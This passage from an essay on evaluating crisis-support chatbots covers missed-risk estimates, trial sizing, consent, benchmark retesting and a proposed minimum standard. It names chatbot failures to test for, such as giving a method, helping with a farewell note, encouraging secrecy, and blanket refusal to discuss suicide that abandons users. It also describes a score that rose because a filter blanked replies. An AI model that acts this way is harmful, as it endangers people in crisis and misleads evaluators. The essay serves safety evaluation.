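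Clinicians read none of the roughly 19,200 conversations that fell below these thresholds. If they had read a random 1,000 of them and found no missed risk, the true rate of missed risk could still have been as high as 0.3%, or about 58 conversations. That figure would be less impressive than the published one but much better supported. The clinicians also didn't check what Ash wrote in the 456 conversations where its classifier had responded, because the crisis banner counted as success.

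Four of the six people who wrote the study work for Slingshot, but the study describes its estimate as a lower bound, and few companies have published this much about their failures. An outside auditor could repeat the analysis on a random sample of unflagged conversations if users had agreed to let someone read them.

The error rates in OpenAI's tests also don't represent ordinary use, because the tests consist of conversations chosen for being likely to go wrong. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update reduced undesired replies about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real traffic. But it warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly.

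### How large a trial would have to be

Only a randomized trial can show whether a chatbot's replies make people safer than they would otherwise have been. The number of people it needs depends on how common the outcome is and how much the chatbot changes it. For two groups of equal size, with rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, a standard approximation is:

*n* per group ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

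The 7.85 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the trial would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive. For a fall in suicidal behavior from 5% to 3%, the sum is 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,500 people per group. The rates in this table are illustrations, not predictions:

| Outcome | Change to detect | People per group |
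|---|---|---|
| Suicidal behavior | 5% to 3% | 1,500 |
| Suicidal behavior | 5% to 4% | 6,700 |
| Suicidal behavior among people at lower risk | 0.5% to 0.3% | 15,600 |
| Telling another person within a week | 30% to 40% | 350 |

The first row is close to what Stanley and colleagues observed with safety plans and follow-up calls. A chatbot that makes no calls would probably achieve less, so the second row is more realistic. If 59% of participants never answered the follow-up, as happened in the Koko trial, the 6,700 would grow to more than 16,000. The people who didn't answer might also be the worst off.

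Testing Utah's standard would take a similar number of people. If 5% of people showed suicidal behavior with either a chatbot or a therapist, and the state would tolerate a rate up to one percentage point higher with the chatbot, ruling out a larger difference would take about 7,500 people per group. A trial with suicide as the outcome is close to impossible. Detecting a 20% reduction from the worldwide rate of about nine in 100,000 a year would take nearly four million people per group. ChatGPT has enough users, but OpenAI would have to find out which of them had died.

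Researchers will therefore have to rely mostly on short-term outcomes. They could ask about suicidal intent before and after the conversation and again the next day. They could also ask whether the person had told anyone, contacted a service or made their surroundings safer. The last row of the table shows how much smaller this can make a trial. These outcomes matter to people in crisis, and the limited role is meant to encourage them to tell someone.

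A more immediate outcome can still mislead researchers. For example, a study that measured only suicidal thoughts would have missed the effect of safety planning on adults' suicidal behavior. Feeling relief after talking to a chatbot might make someone less inclined to tell anyone else, so a trial should measure both relief and contact with other people. Researchers should decide beforehand what they would conclude if one rose and the other fell.

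### What to compare the chatbot with

A trial could give everyone the same crisis banner and emergency options and randomize only what the chatbot writes, so the control group would still have access to help. One group might get the product's current replies and the other replies from a model trained for the limited role. A trial could also compare the limited role with a hard stop, since companies already use both approaches and nobody knows which is safer.

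Consent is harder to obtain, because someone who is suicidal can't be expected to read a research agreement. A company could instead invite adults to join the trial when they open an account or change their settings, and remind them later that they can leave. People who volunteer may differ from those who don't, but this is better than experimenting on people in crisis without their knowledge. An independent board should monitor the results and be able to stop the trial.

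The first such trial could take place in emergency departments, as Dimeff's pilot did. Patients leaving the hospital would also be suitable, because their risk is high and a clinic can follow them up. They are less like people who have never told anyone, so a later trial would have to reach those people too.

### Testing every new version

A developer may replace a chatbot before a year-long trial of it ends. The trial would still be useful if the researchers also scored its conversations with a rubric, because they could see which behaviors were associated with better outcomes, and the developer could check that its next model still showed those behaviors. None of the rubrics discussed here yet has evidence linking the behaviors it scores to better outcomes, so a high score is hard to interpret.

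Retesting also has to examine more than the total score, which can rise even when the model's replies get worse. Claude Fable 5.1 scored about two points higher on DistressBench than Fable 5, which had lost points because a filter blanked out many of its replies. On the 668 conversations that both versions answered, Fable 5.1 scored lower, at 72.6% against 74.9%.

Tests have to cover the whole product, because a change to the system prompt or a filter can matter as much as a new model. OpenAI has long included suicide and self-harm in its standard pre-release tests, and in October 2025 it announced that it would add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies. Every significant change to a prompt or filter should go through the same tests.

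Tests also become less useful over time. Stamatis and colleagues repeated two older sets of safety tests on Ash and several versions of GPT, and every model gave a safe response at least 98.9% of the time. Such tests can still catch a disastrous update, but they no longer separate good models from mediocre ones. Because published questions may end up in training data, DistressBench keeps half of its conversations private, and K-Bench withholds its operational test materials. However, outsiders then can't easily check whether the hidden questions are any good.

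### A minimum standard

For a chatbot limited to recognizing danger, steadying the person and handing over to people, a workable minimum might be:

1. The developer publishes what the chatbot should do in a crisis. Clinicians from several organizations and people who have been suicidal help write the rubric, and it lists the points on which they disagree.
2. An independent examiner runs at least 3,000 simulated high-risk conversations on the finished product, including long ones and ones with only indirect signs. Clinicians read every conversation that any of several LLM judges flags, plus a random 300 that none did. They find no case in which the chatbot supplies a method, helps with a farewell note, encourages secrecy or leaves someone in obvious danger without a route to help.
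3. In a blind comparison, the chatbot does at least as well as newly qualified crisis counselors at asking about suicide, making a plan and connecting the person with someone.
4. Consenting adults use it under clinical supervision before general release. Outside auditors read a random sample of their conversations, flagged or not, and researchers ask users how they are a day and a week later.
5. The developer repeats the second step after every significant change to the model, prompt or filters, publishes any decline, and withdraws a version that fails.
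6. The developer doesn't advertise that the chatbot prevents suicide, or train it for open-ended counseling, until a randomized trial supports doing so.

Critics of chatbots will find this too lenient, because it allows a general release before anyone has shown that users are safer. The second step could also miss many failures. Finding none in 3,000 conversations means, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 0.1%. If ChatGPT has 1.8 million users a week with signs of suicidal planning or intent, a rate just under that limit could mean nearly 1,800 serious failures a week. Testing 30,000 conversations would lower the limit tenfold, and the largest companies could probably afford it, but the simulated users would be no more realistic.

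Developers may object that the standard is too slow because people in crisis are already using the current models. That is a good reason to release urgent corrections first and run the full tests afterwards. For example, a company that discovers its chatbot will write a farewell note on the third request should fix that immediately. The objection is a weaker reason to skip supervised deployment for a new way of counseling people, which could introduce failures of its own.

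The cost would fall hardest on small companies and on people who publish open models. A shared examiner, paid for by the largest developers but independent of them, could spread that cost. But nobody can withdraw an open model once others have downloaded it, so the duty for these models would have to fall on whoever offers the chatbot to the public.

Companies might also avoid validation by having their chatbots refuse to discuss suicide. A standard that applied only to chatbots with crisis training would reward them for this. The standard should therefore cover every widely used general-purpose chatbot, including those that use a hard stop, and the blind comparison with counselors should count abandoning a user as a failure.
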